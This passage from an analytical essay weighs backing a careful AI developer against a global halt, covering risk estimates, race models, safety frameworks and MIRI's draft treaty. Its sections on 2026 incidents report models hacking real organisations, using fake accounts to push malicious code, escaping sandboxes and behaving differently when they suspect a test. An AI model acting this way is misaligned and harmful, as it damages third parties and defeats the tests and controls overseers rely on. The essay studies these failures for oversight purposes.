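Some researchers have nevertheless become much more optimistic. In January 2026, David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. The new figure assumes no further progress on alignment. He found current models better aligned than he had expected, and he is hopeful about using trusted but weaker AIs to supervise stronger ones.

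At Dalrymple's estimate of 5–8%, humanity is near the top of the curve, where more care reduces the risk by less than it would in the middle because there is less risk left to remove. His estimate would also reverse the comparison with a halt in the illustrative model, because survival without a halt would be at least 92%, higher than the 85% assumed with one. A supporter of a halt who accepted his figure would have to show that halting is safer than the model assumes.

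Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his AI safety job because he thought current methods would be enough, gives a reason to think that partial adequacy improves the odds. He argues that developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from each failure, because no new model will suddenly be able to overpower everyone. He expects no such jump because training is expensive, a model improves fairly slowly during it, and progress so far has been smooth. Yudkowsky's case requires the opposite. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* attributes to him, Soares and the researcher John Wentworth the view that capabilities will jump sharply at AGI and that people will get only one try. It adds that Christiano and the staff of the major labs do not share this view.

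Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, comes closest to directly estimating how much risk falls as precautions improve. Transformer reports that he considers risk "very elastic to how much people try" and thinks international coordination and heavy investment in safety could bring the existential risk from misalignment down to 7%. On this view, partial improvement is valuable. But the 7% figure depends on coordination between countries as well as on careful companies, so it supports the middle position at least as much as it supports backing one developer.

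### The midpoint may move

The midpoint, treated so far as fixed, probably rises with the AI's capability. A developer needs far less care to build a safe chatbot than to build a safe superintelligence. On the logistic curve, the chance of survival depends only on the difference between care and difficulty, *x* − *m*. With a *k* of 2, care of 4 gives an 88% chance of survival when the difficulty is 3 and a 0.03% chance when it is 8. A developer could therefore build safe systems for years and then fail when it builds a superintelligence.

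In an exchange with Ray, Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee speaking for himself, accepted that present methods won't work for an AI of unlimited power, but asked what happens at intermediate levels. If an AI with an IQ of 150 can help align one with an IQ of 155, and that one can help with 160, then the care taken might increase as alignment gets harder. The process only has to continue until some AI is capable enough to help end the period of acute risk. Thomas asked where critics expect it to fail, and whether that would be before or after this point.

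Ray found the argument new and fairly reasonable, but worried that if an AI could invent such powerful technology quickly, only a slight change in training would make it dangerous. Ray also doubted that a large company could manage the transition. Its leaders would need to recognise that they were no longer answering the right question with their experiments, while running a business that depended on carrying on.

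Geoffrey Irving gave a similar warning in an interview with Tom Reed for 80,000 Hours on 29 June 2026. Irving was formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), had done safety research at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and had recently co-founded Resolution, an alignment research nonprofit. He expects superintelligence in two to three years, but says it could take 10–20.

Irving describes the leading companies' plans as a mixture of training a model to have a good character, using AI to help supervise AI, and monitoring the results closely. He thinks this could work but that nobody has a strong argument that it will. He expects a "phase shift" when models pass human level, and all the companies' evidence comes from before that point. If he is right, making models safe could abruptly become harder at the point when failures would do the most harm.

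Irving illustrated the problem with Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot from around 2022. DeepMind had trained it mostly to answer factual questions, and it was fairly good at avoiding racist statements. When DeepMind also trained it to write poetry, it still behaved well on factual questions but would readily write appalling racist poems. DeepMind could notice this and try again. Irving worries that a serious enough failure in a superintelligence may leave no chance to do so.

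Irving recalls sketching this disagreement on blackboards with Amodei at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019, when Amodei expected a model trained on good behaviour to generalise to good behaviour as it grew. Irving now thinks that more capable models may well generalise better, but that companies rely on this too much. He wants governments to slow development immediately. So someone can think the companies' plans have a real chance of success and still want a slowdown, because success is so uncertain.

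Researchers at the companies admit the same gap in their evidence. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, told Transformer that the field is still doing alignment "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. His colleague Evan Hubinger agreed that the crucial problem is overseeing systems smarter than people. Leike also thinks developers can improve their safeguards step by step as models advance, so he and Irving disagree less about the present evidence than about how far anyone can extrapolate from it.

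### Claude's record in 2026

Anthropic's models provide the most detailed public record of whether a careful developer can correct a fault. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and reported that its automated assessment had found a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of the earlier Opus 4.8. Within two months the company had to explain several incidents in which Claude acted against real people and organisations.

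Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left the internet connected, and the model ran without its usual safeguards against hacking. In 9 of 43 runs, it took actions outside the test that affected real people or organisations. The model used fake accounts to pressure a developer into approving malicious code (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026).

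Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other incidents, in which an outside partner mistakenly told Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. The models were in fact connected, and they broke into other organisations' systems. Anthropic later searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as severe.

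These tests show that the June assessment had missed something important, although they don't measure how often Claude would do such things for an ordinary customer, because they asked for hacking and removed safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both faults in earlier system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, so its staff knew about them but had underestimated what they could lead to. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

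Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November, did much better. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests in a sandbox (an isolated environment meant to limit what an AI can reach) that Anthropic had deliberately weakened. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. Anthropic kept its overall risk rating at "low".

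Siren, Anthropic's test of this kind, gives a model a routine task and places something useful outside the sandbox (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026, *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*). Recent Claude models still reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but when they did, they behaved badly far less often than earlier models. Simple measures, such as describing the sandbox's rules to the model, reduced how often models reached outside by up to 96%.

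This is good evidence that effort can change how current models behave. In about five months, Anthropic's models went from misusing what was outside the sandbox in two out of five scenarios to doing so in about one out of thirty. Garriga-Alonso's argument predicts this kind of progress when developers survive their mistakes. But the evidence only compares Claude with earlier versions of Claude. The case for helping Anthropic win depends on the difference between *v* and *r*, and finding that difference requires running similar tests on its competitors' models.

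### When the model recognises the test

A model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagreed about whether newer models had behaved better because of better training or because they were more aware of being evaluated.

Mythos 5.2 makes this harder to resolve. Pogorelec reports that it said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and that Anthropic thinks this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. Because some recognition never appears in what the model writes, Anthropic also examined its internal activity with interpretability tools and had a judge score each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model's awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice it made. The LessWrong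 writer cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that score, against 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

By a rough calculation, test recognition would explain the whole improvement in the sandbox only if Mythos 5.2 recognised about 92% of the scenarios. This assumes that it never misbehaves when it recognises a test and is otherwise as reckless as Mythos 5. If it recognised 43% and never misbehaved in those, it would be misbehaving in about 5.4% of the rest, still far below Mythos 5's 39%.

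Most of the improvement looks real if the 43% applies to the sandbox. But that figure comes from Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, which is a different test, and Mythos 5.2 may have recognised a much larger or smaller share of the sandbox scenarios.

Recognition does not always improve behaviour, either. In four of the 2026 incidents, Claude was told that it was in a simulation and then broke into real systems. A model that thinks nothing is real may behave more recklessly than one that thinks a customer is relying on it. This gives weight to cheema's main complaint that Anthropic has given little or no estimate of how much awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to behave the same way whether or not it thinks someone is testing it. If Anthropic could show that Claude does this, frequent recognition would be much less worrying.

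### Movement along the curve or better scores

Claude's odds of misbehaviour in the sandbox fell by a factor of about 20. There is little reason to expect the odds of catastrophe to move with them, because a superintelligence could fail in ways that no sandbox test on a weaker model would reveal. If the odds of catastrophe had fallen by the same factor, then with a *k* of 2 Anthropic would have gained 1.5 points of care on the success curve. From a starting point of 2, the chance of survival would rise from 2% to 27% with a midpoint of 4, and from 0.0006% to 0.012% with a midpoint of 8. The result would still depend almost entirely on the midpoint, which the sandbox test does not measure.

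Both sides would have expected the November results. An optimist expects training to make models safer, and Yudkowsky also expects it to work while a system is too weak to fool the people correcting it. Someone who thought the results were 90% likely if the optimist is right, and 70% likely if Yudkowsky is right, should move only from 50% to 56% in favour of the optimist. Repeated success with weak models deserves some weight, particularly against the older claim that even weak models would be hard to control, but it can't settle what happens above human level.

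Anthropic's own reasoning relies on this kind of extrapolation. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is very unlikely, partly because of the company's experience with earlier models. The limitations it lists include that a model's tendencies might change suddenly with scale and that models might recognise tests more often than the company believes. These are Irving's concern and cheema's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees that the new model's misalignment risk is low but says that such ratings are ultimately a matter of "vibes", because Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then makes a judgement.

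Specialised tests also become less informative once developers start working to pass them. Anthropic now runs Siren on new Claude models before release and uses the results to decide what to fix. That is sensible, but a later model could score better on Siren because its developers had fixed the faults it tests for, and still do badly in a new situation, as Sparrow did with poetry.

Predictions that could fail would give better evidence of movement along the curve. Before training a more capable model, a developer could publish how it expects the model to behave in kinds of situations it has never used for training or testing, and let outsiders choose the situations. The developer could also compare how the model behaves when it suspects a test and when it doesn't. If the predictions held through several large increases in capability, that would be a reason to think care was keeping pace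 with difficulty. If behaviour became worse or less predictable with each increase, that would be early evidence that the midpoint was moving away.

Even this would stop short of superintelligence, since, as Irving points out, experiments on frontier models can only approach it from below. Resolution plans to add small experiments and mathematical models that reproduce the problem of supervising something more capable than the supervisor. It hopes to learn which training methods fail under those conditions before anyone uses them at full scale. Proof that a company's preferred method cannot work above human level would also be useful, because it would give that company, and any government watching it, a specific reason to stop.

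## Whether a careful developer improves the field or speeds the race

Even if extra care makes a project safer, its developer could still make the world more dangerous through its effect on rivals. Karnofsky expects rivals to copy a careful developer's precautions and compete for the people who want to work there. Critics of Anthropic reply that a careful company also adds competition, which makes companies hurry. Models of races help explain when each effect should be stronger, and they can now be compared with what has happened in the more than three years since Anthropic published its first scaling policy.

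### How teams trade safety for speed

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a simple model of a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability *s*, whatever precautions the other teams took, and otherwise causes a disaster.

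A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The larger *μ* is, the less a team gains by dropping a precaution, because differences in skill are more likely to decide the race.

In the simplest version, nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Each of *n* teams then has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one of them lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing. But it also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

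*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*),

or at total safety if this comes to more than 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*, so it rises with the number of teams and with their enmity.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the game for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. When everyone's capability is public, the most capable team always wins, and the safety it can afford is its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*. At that level, the runner-up gains nothing by taking the extra risk needed to overtake. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when *μ* is 1:

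| What teams know | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everybody's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know how capable they and their rivals are. A team takes risks to catch up if it knows it is weak, or to stay ahead if it knows a rival is close.

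Extra teams usually add danger too. But if teams know only their own capability, with *μ* at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks in this version and a weak team seldom beats four others.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, building trust between them and favouring lines of research in which teams gain little by being reckless. Karnofsky's plan to invent precautions that are easy to copy resembles the last suggestion, because developers gain less by skipping such precautions. People who left OpenAI founded Anthropic, which added a team rather than merging existing ones.

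The later model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives less reason to hope that fear will slow anyone down. Investors who might make a costly, irreversible mistake usually do better to wait. But when the winner gains a large advantage and a disaster would hit everybody, the players in this model race however large the disaster is, because holding back doesn't protect them from a disaster caused by a rival. On this view, evidence of danger changes a rival's behaviour only if the rival also believes that its own restraint would make a difference.

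### Adding a careful team

In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, all the teams have the same values, so none is inherently more careful. One can extend it by adding a team that insists on total safety whatever the others do. Suppose that *μ* and *e* are both 1, that nobody knows how capable any team is, and that the other teams, the racers, choose whatever level of safety serves them best.

| Teams | Safety the racers choose | Chance of disaster |
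|---|---|---|
| Two racers | 0.50 | 50% |
| One racer and one careful team | 0.82 | 12% |
| Two racers and one careful team | 0.48 | 50% |
| Three racers | 0.33 | 67% |

If a careful team replaces one of two racers, the danger falls by three-quarters, partly because the remaining racer has a slow opponent and less need to hurry. If the careful team instead joins both racers, the danger barely changes, because the racers still compete with each other and the careful team wins less than 4% of the time. If the careful team then lowers its standards to keep up, the danger rises to 67%.

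The extended model leaves out the benefits that Anthropic's supporters count on most, such as precautions that rivals copy and evidence that persuades governments. Still, its results suggest that a careful newcomer's entry is justified only if it brings those indirect benefits. The newcomer is unlikely to finish first without compromising on safety, and compromising enough to finish first would add to the pressure on everyone else.

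### How safety frameworks spread

The best evidence of copying comes from scaling policies. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023 and reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. Some companies also built filters like Anthropic's to block help with biological weapons. By early 2026, GovAI counted 11 other companies with similar frameworks, many of them modeled on Anthropic's.

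California, New York and the European Union then borrowed the idea and began to require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. According to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), the European requirement came into force in August 2025. These laws may be the most lasting result of Anthropic's example, since a company can't drop a legal requirement at will, as it can a voluntary policy.

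Anthropic deserves only part of the credit for the spread of safety frameworks. METR was also promoting them in 2023, and at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish them. Many would probably have done so without Anthropic, though perhaps later and with fewer examples to copy. By 2026, legal requirements were also contributing. The Future of Life Institute found that five companies, including Meta and xAI, had published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. It also found that the frameworks sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

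Anthropic's assessment of its policy is mixed. The policy pushed its staff to build better safeguards, and in May 2025 the company activated stricter protections, called ASL-3, mainly to stop people with modest resources from making chemical or biological weapons. But Anthropic had also hoped that evidence of a model crossing a dangerous threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. That mostly didn't happen, because nobody could tell whether a model had crossed the threshold.

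Biology is its main example. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out. The results were ambiguous, and by the time such studies end, more powerful models are already available. This weakens the argument that a careful developer can supply the evidence for a halt. Anthropic had privileged access to frontier models and wanted to find clear warning signs, yet it could not make a strong public case even about one fairly concrete danger.

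### How the promises weakened

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. According to GovAI, the original 2023 version already had an exception, which let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, let the company lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protections.

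The February 2026 revision made the exception the main principle. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic said it made the change because it worried that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" if it paused alone, though it added that this situation had not yet arisen.

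Three promises in the new policy depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model it has built or is about to build, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- If every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of this kind, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions, and will delay until it does.
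- If one competitor invents a better precaution that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

Under the last promise, Anthropic would copy its rivals as well as be copied by them. GovAI's reviewers thought this promise supported a race to the top. They disliked the revision at first but came to see it more favourably, partly because Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard and partly because it promised regular reports on the risks of its models. They worried that other companies would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding such reports.

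By June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Anthropic's February revision can't fairly be blamed for all of this, because OpenAI had already updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 to allow weaker requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That month, Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* described a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days, a description OpenAI called unfair. Still, Anthropic had adopted its own broad exception six months before OpenAI did. Both companies may have been responding to the same competition, or OpenAI may have learned from Anthropic, since companies can copy a careful rival's exceptions as well as its promises.

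A published framework also needs people to apply it. At OpenAI, that was the job of the Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. The next day, OpenAI denied disbanding the team. In *OpenAI preparedness team*, Constantin (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the team still existed and that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

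The two accounts agree that senior staff in existing teams now handle separate risks. Constantin objects that no single team has a complete picture of the risks any more, although Jain could presumably assemble one. Nobody appears to have lost a job, so the change could be harmless. But it shows that outsiders can learn little by counting frameworks, since OpenAI could reorganise the people who carry out its framework without changing the document. OpenAI had earlier disbanded its smaller, seven-person mission alignment team, as Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported.

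### Relative and absolute grades

If careful companies raise the others' standards, the differences between them should shrink as everyone improves. The AI Safety Index offers a rough check. For the summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute collected, up to 3 June, public documents and companies' survey answers. Its experts graded each company in six domains against absolute standards, using weights they chose themselves. The institute averaged their grades, counting an A as 4 and an F as 0. It had graded seven of the same companies a year earlier.

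| Company | Overall grade, 2026 | Score, 2026 | Score, 2025 | Existential safety, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | 2.64 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | 2.10 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | 1.76 | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | 1.06 | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | 0.62 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | – | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | 1.23 | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | 0.37 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | – | F |

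Six of the seven companies improved, and Anthropic's lead over OpenAI shrank from 0.54 to 0.38 points. This is roughly what a race to the top would produce, but the changes are small and the institute used different indicators each year. xAI's score fell by almost half, so a good example evidently doesn't influence every company, and the danger from a race may depend on the companies that don't follow it.

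Anthropic led in five of the six domains, and OpenAI led in risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with more outside testers. But the two companies tied on existential safety, the domain closest to the question of who should build AGI. Someone who wants to back the most careful developer can use the ranking as a general guide, but it is of little use on that question. The panel called even the constructive attempts in this domain "entirely inadequate", so the absolute marks support MIRI's premise that nobody is adequate.

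The experts recommended that Anthropic reverse its February retreat on pausing, and that OpenAI stop its leaders from overriding its internal safety advisers. They also noted that since 2024 Anthropic, which had the best overall grade, had dropped earlier bans on military uses of its models, as had OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. They criticised Anthropic in particular for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab that killed many civilians.

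The grades mostly reflect companies' practices and disclosures. They don't certify that a particular model is safe in use, as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions. OpenAI had the best marks for risk assessment only weeks before the public learned that its models had broken out of a test.

### Nobody has a year's lead

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when all capabilities are public, the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. Capabilities are now fairly public. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, so each company can see roughly how its rivals' released models compare with its own.

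In its brief of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, the generally available version of Mythos 5.2, a record score of 174, up from the 169 held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Six days later, Epoch AI reported that a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had roughly tied it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, also places the two models at the top of the index.

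The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, the one-year lead that Yudkowsky asked for in 2017 would equal about 14 points, and the two-year lead in his "adequate" grade about 28. Fable 5.2 beat the old record by five points, which is only about four months of progress.

The order of the companies also changes often. In an earlier comparison, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic by 166 to 164, or about seven weeks of progress. Epoch AI's later figures put GPT-6 Astra at 169. Claude Fable 5.1 was still ahead on software engineering.

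These scores can't measure a lead in unreleased models, and a high score doesn't mean a company is close to AGI. Hong tested six models, including the two leaders, on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Anthropic or OpenAI might have a larger lead in some ability that the benchmarks miss, but neither has demonstrated one. A careful developer can't safely slow down unless it knows its lead is large enough.

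Anthropic's promise to delay when it is ahead has little effect now. The promise applies only if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon match Anthropic, and in November a competitor matched its best public model within days. Supporters who want Anthropic to use a lead for safety work would have to help it get much further ahead or slow everyone else down. Helping it get further ahead would intensify the race, at least for a while, and slowing everyone else down would require some of the international controls that MIRI wants.

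The race model probably exaggerates the current pressure on companies to skip precautions. Taken strictly, it implies that companies this close together should take almost none, but the leading ones take quite a few. The model assumes that there is a single finish line and that every precaution puts a company at a disadvantage, while today's companies release new products every few months to customers who may prefer reliable ones. The model could become more accurate near AGI, if companies come to believe that whoever finishes first will win everything.

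### The incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, models from several developers broke into other organisations' systems during tests. The first case to become public was OpenAI's, an attack on Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic began disclosing its own on 30 July. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* also mentions similar reports after the one about OpenAI.

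Nobody can rank the companies by counting these cases, because the companies ran different tests with different safeguards and did not all search equally hard for failures. Anthropic searched its transcripts, and a company that never did so would have fewer incidents to report. The cases are still evidence against the idea that Anthropic's extra care had spared it its rivals' failures. Companies with grades from C+ to D+ had the same kind of accident within a few months, which suggests that they share weaknesses in how they train and contain models. Supporters of Anthropic can fairly reply that what a company does next matters, and point to Mythos 5.2's much better sandbox results.

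The incidents also make it harder to credit a careful developer for improvements elsewhere. In August, OpenAI paused some of its training and announced new security rules (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*) because of its own accident, not a rival's good example.

California sued OpenAI in November, and Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*, link the suit to the Hugging Face attack. Linford (2026), *Patching AI-found flaws becomes the new bottleneck*, includes a headline from an earlier edition of that newsletter, which gives the number of loss-of-control incidents in the suit as 80. If OpenAI is more careful in 2027, the accident, the lawsuit, new laws and Anthropic's example could each explain some of the change, and nobody will be able to separate their effects cleanly.

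### Whether Anthropic sped things up

The charge that Anthropic's founders accelerated AI starts with work they did before the company existed. In January 2020, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* showed that language models improve predictably with more parameters, data and computing power. Its authors included Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei, who all later helped found Anthropic. Brown was also first author on OpenAI's GPT-3 paper a few months later. Critics argue that this work showed every laboratory and investor that larger models would be worth the money, and so helped start the race that Anthropic now gives as its reason for staying at the frontier.

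The usual reply is that somebody else would soon have found the same pattern. That is very likely, because other companies were also training larger language models, but "soon" could mean six months or three years. Even a short delay might have been valuable if safety researchers had used it well. But predictable scaling also gave those researchers early warning that much more capable systems were coming. The argument is mostly about what a few people did at OpenAI. Even if the critics are right, shutting down Anthropic today would not erase that knowledge.

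The second part of the charge is that Anthropic itself speeds up the race. The company held back the first Claude in 2022, which may have delayed the commercial race by a few months, but the race began anyway when OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Four years later, Anthropic is setting records on Epoch AI's index, which is hard to describe as merely keeping up. These records give rivals a target and their investors a reason to spend more.

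The events of November show why this effect is so hard to measure. GPT-6.2 Astra matched Fable 5.2 within days, so OpenAI must have developed most of the model before seeing Anthropic's results. Fable 5.2's release therefore can't explain why OpenAI had such a capable model. Years of competition between the two companies might explain it, but so might OpenAI's competition with Google or its own ambitions.

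Funding raises the same problem. According to *Anthropic's Nasdaq debut opens its books to public scrutiny* (Linford, 2026), Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Anthropic added little to the speed of the field if the buyers would otherwise have put that money into OpenAI or xAI, but a lot if many would have invested in something other than AI.

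In the extended race model, whether a careful developer helps depends on which teams would exist without it. If Anthropic had not been founded, another racer might have taken its place, or the field might have had one racer fewer. Its founders might have stayed at OpenAI, where they could have made the company more careful, more capable or both. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so Carlsmith's judgement that Anthropic does more good than harm and the critics' judgement that it does not both depend on a guess.

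Some evidence could still narrow the disagreement. The best sign of a race to the top would be rivals adopting one company's burdensome precaution before any law or accident forced them to. Filters against biological weapons come closest, although public alarm about such weapons may have persuaded several companies separately. Acceleration would be clearest from internal documents showing that a rival moved up a launch, or cut a test short, because of something Anthropic had done. Lawsuits against AI companies might eventually reveal such documents.

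### Who can hold Anthropic to its promises

A careful developer is worth backing only if it stays careful after its supporters have made it powerful. Critics doubt that anything would make Anthropic stay careful. Under the February policy, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose changes to it. The board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to help choose its directors, but does not need the trust's agreement.

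Anthropic often uses its power to revise the policy. After the rewrite of 24 February, it issued new versions on 2 April, 29 April and 26 May, and the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists another on 8 July. Frequent revision is reasonable when the technology changes so quickly, but a promise that the company can rewrite every few weeks gives outsiders better evidence of its present intentions than of what it will do under pressure.

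Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. This protects investors if the trust performs badly, but it also means the trust would be weakest in a conflict with nearly all the large investors.

Anthropic has some internal checks. If it decides to go ahead with a model partly because it adds little to the risk other companies already create, the board and the trust must both approve the report containing that reasoning. Staff can report violations anonymously, and the company has promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. An outside reviewer checks about once a year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures. The Future of Life Institute's panel gave the company a B for governance and accountability, the highest grade among the nine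 companies it assessed.

These checks make it harder for Anthropic to break its policy quietly, but they don't stop it from changing the policy openly, as it did in February. GovAI's reviewers answer that an honest revision is better than a promise the company would not keep. That is a good defence against the accusation of bad faith, but it doesn't answer the complaint that nobody outside the company can hold it to a promise that becomes hard to keep. Independent experts have to review a risk report only if the model is highly capable and Anthropic has removed a significant amount from the public version. GovAI's reviewers note that Anthropic otherwise sets its own goals and grades its own progress.

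The listing could push Anthropic toward speed or toward caution. Its shares closed 17% above their offer price on the first day, and many of the new owners presumably expect rapid growth. A listed company also has to publish much more about its business and can get into legal trouble if it misleads investors. That week, four senators introduced a bill that would require listed companies to disclose AI risks. Disclosure might deter Anthropic from hiding a problem. It would do less to make the company give up revenue, because shareholders would bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe and would collect the profits until it happened.

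Anthropic accepted much of this criticism in its February policy. It wrote that the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant frontier developers. These third parties would decide who must make a case for safety and whether the case is good enough. GovAI's reviewers think Anthropic should campaign harder for such rules, since by its own reasoning no company can solve the problem alone.

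## What a global halt would require and whether it could be obtained

If the same rules bound every frontier developer, nobody would have to rely on one company's promises. MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025 (Scher et al.) describes how governments could enforce very strict rules of this kind and verify compliance. People who call a halt unrealistic sometimes mean that nobody could enforce it, and sometimes that no government would agree to it. The draft mostly addresses enforcement. Whether governments would adopt it depends on politics, which changed a good deal during 2026.

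### Who would run it

The United States and China would form an executive council, which could later admit other countries. Every council decision would need the consent of both, and either could veto decisions by the technical body that ran the system day to day. In MIRI's annotated treaty, two-thirds of a council could approve an exception to the training ban, but under this draft a single government could block one. The head of the technical body could change a limit immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

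Other countries could join the coalition, but they would have no vote unless the council admitted them. Scher and colleagues justify this by noting that the two powers host most frontier AI development and that an agreement is easier to update when few governments have to consent. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

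A country without a vote would join partly for access to chips. Members could buy AI chips and keep running existing models under supervision, while exporters would normally refuse to sell to non-members.

### Limits on training and chips

The draft would limit new training runs to 10²⁴ operations and further training of any existing model to 10²³. The second limit is there because developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025 and released many of them openly. Nobody can recall the released models, but governments could stop people from greatly improving them.

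A developer planning a run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would have to show the technical body all its code and data and use only approved methods. Inspectors from the United States and China would be on site, and both would have to approve the run in writing. Smaller runs would need no permission.

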